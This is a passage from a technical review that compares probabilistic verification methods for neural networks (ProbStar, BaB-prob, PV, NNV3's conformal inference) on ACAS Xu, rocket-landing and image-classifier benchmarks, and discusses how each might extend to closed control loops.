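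Part of each range is the probability in the tails, outside the cutoff. Li and colleagues probably used the same limits as StarV, because their lower bounds on safety never exceed 0.9866, the probability inside a box cut off at three standard deviations. Without the tails, their undecided probability for network 1-6 is only 0.0019, compared with 0.050 for ProbStar.

The running times need more caution. The largest speed-up, a factor of 23, was on network 1-6, which Li and colleagues had used to tune their method by trying 250 combinations of settings. For the other eight networks, the factor was between 2.3 and 8.2. With parallel computing, it was between 1.1 and 6.8 across all nine, but their method then ran on a graphics processor while ProbStar ran on ordinary processor cores. ProbStar's non-parallel times are also 8.996 times its parallel times in every row. Separate measurements would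 not agree so closely, so one set was presumably calculated from the other.

On the four rocket-landing problems, with a threshold of 10⁻³, boxes reduced the width of the range from 0.715 to 0.651, 0.832 to 0.263, 0.554 to 0.230 and 0.357 to 0.079. They were 2.4 to 14 times faster without parallel computing. Because the threshold is coarse, this comparison tests quick, rough answers. At 10⁻⁵, ProbStar's ranges were much narrower but took longer to compute.

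Li and colleagues' method also works for curved activation functions, which ProbStar cannot handle. In tests on nine tanh networks trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks, it finished in 1 to 22 minutes and produced ranges 0.0135 to 0.0775 wide.

*BaB-prob* includes no comparison with ProbStar. It compares its method with PROVEN, with a semidefinite programming method, and with PV, the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, which computes guaranteed bounds by dividing the input space into boxes. On ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, PV decided 92% within a limit of 120 seconds, and the two versions of BaB-prob decided about 48%. On a set of image classifiers with 784 inputs, PV decided 19% and the two versions of BaB-prob decided 100% and 96%. Splitting neurons, as BaB-prob does, therefore worked better than splitting boxes only on the problems with hundreds of inputs.

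In Li and colleagues' tests, a basic branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side of a box exceeded a two-hour limit on each of the nine ACAS Xu networks. This is consistent with PV's good result, because PV could stop once it knew whether a probability was above 0.95, while the basic method had to reduce every undecided box to a mass below 10⁻⁵.

### Which methods handle closed loops

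ProbStar is the only one of these methods with published probabilities for a neural control loop, and those are only for linear plants. Li and colleagues, *BaB-prob*, and Goubault and Putot's comparison with ProbStar all analyse single networks, although Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda give closed-loop control as the motivation for their work in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*.

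One can turn a finite run of a loop into a single network by joining copies of the controller and the plant, as Hashemi and colleagues do for temporal logic. The initial state and all the disturbances then become inputs. With 50 noise coordinates, splitting each into just two intervals would produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, boxes. An adaptive method may need far fewer, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the number of boxes in theirs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

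Neuron splitting looks more promising for such loops, given *BaB-prob*'s results with many inputs, though the number of branches can multiply at every time step. A confidence interval for the total probability mass avoids the box problem because it doesn't require subdividing the stars, and ProbStar could add one without changing how it propagates sets.

### Conformal inference in NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a different kind of statistical guarantee for networks too large for exact analysis. The method trains a simpler model to approximate the network, measures the approximation's error on random calibration inputs and enlarges the output set accordingly. In a test on TinyYOLO, an object detector, the resulting set contains the output of a new random input with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence over the choice of calibration inputs.

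The test used 9,230 calibration inputs for each property, which fits a rule that lets one of them fall outside the set. If a set missed more than 0.1% of all inputs, the probability that at most one of 9,230 random inputs fell outside it would be below 0.1%.

If the set avoids the unsafe region, the violation probability is at most 0.1%, with the stated confidence. NNV3 established this for three properties in 111 to 132 seconds each. Tumlin and colleagues point out that the set may omit some outputs, so unlike an exact star analysis, the result cannot prove that violations are impossible. It also does not measure how rare violations are. By the same rule, lowering the limit from 0.1% to 0.001% would take about 920,000 calibration inputs.

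NNV3 supports control loops, but this test covered a single network. Applying the guarantee separately at each of 50 steps would allow a total failure probability of up to 5%. The calibration inputs at each step would also have to follow the distribution of states that the loop produces at that step. Sampling whole trajectories would avoid both problems.
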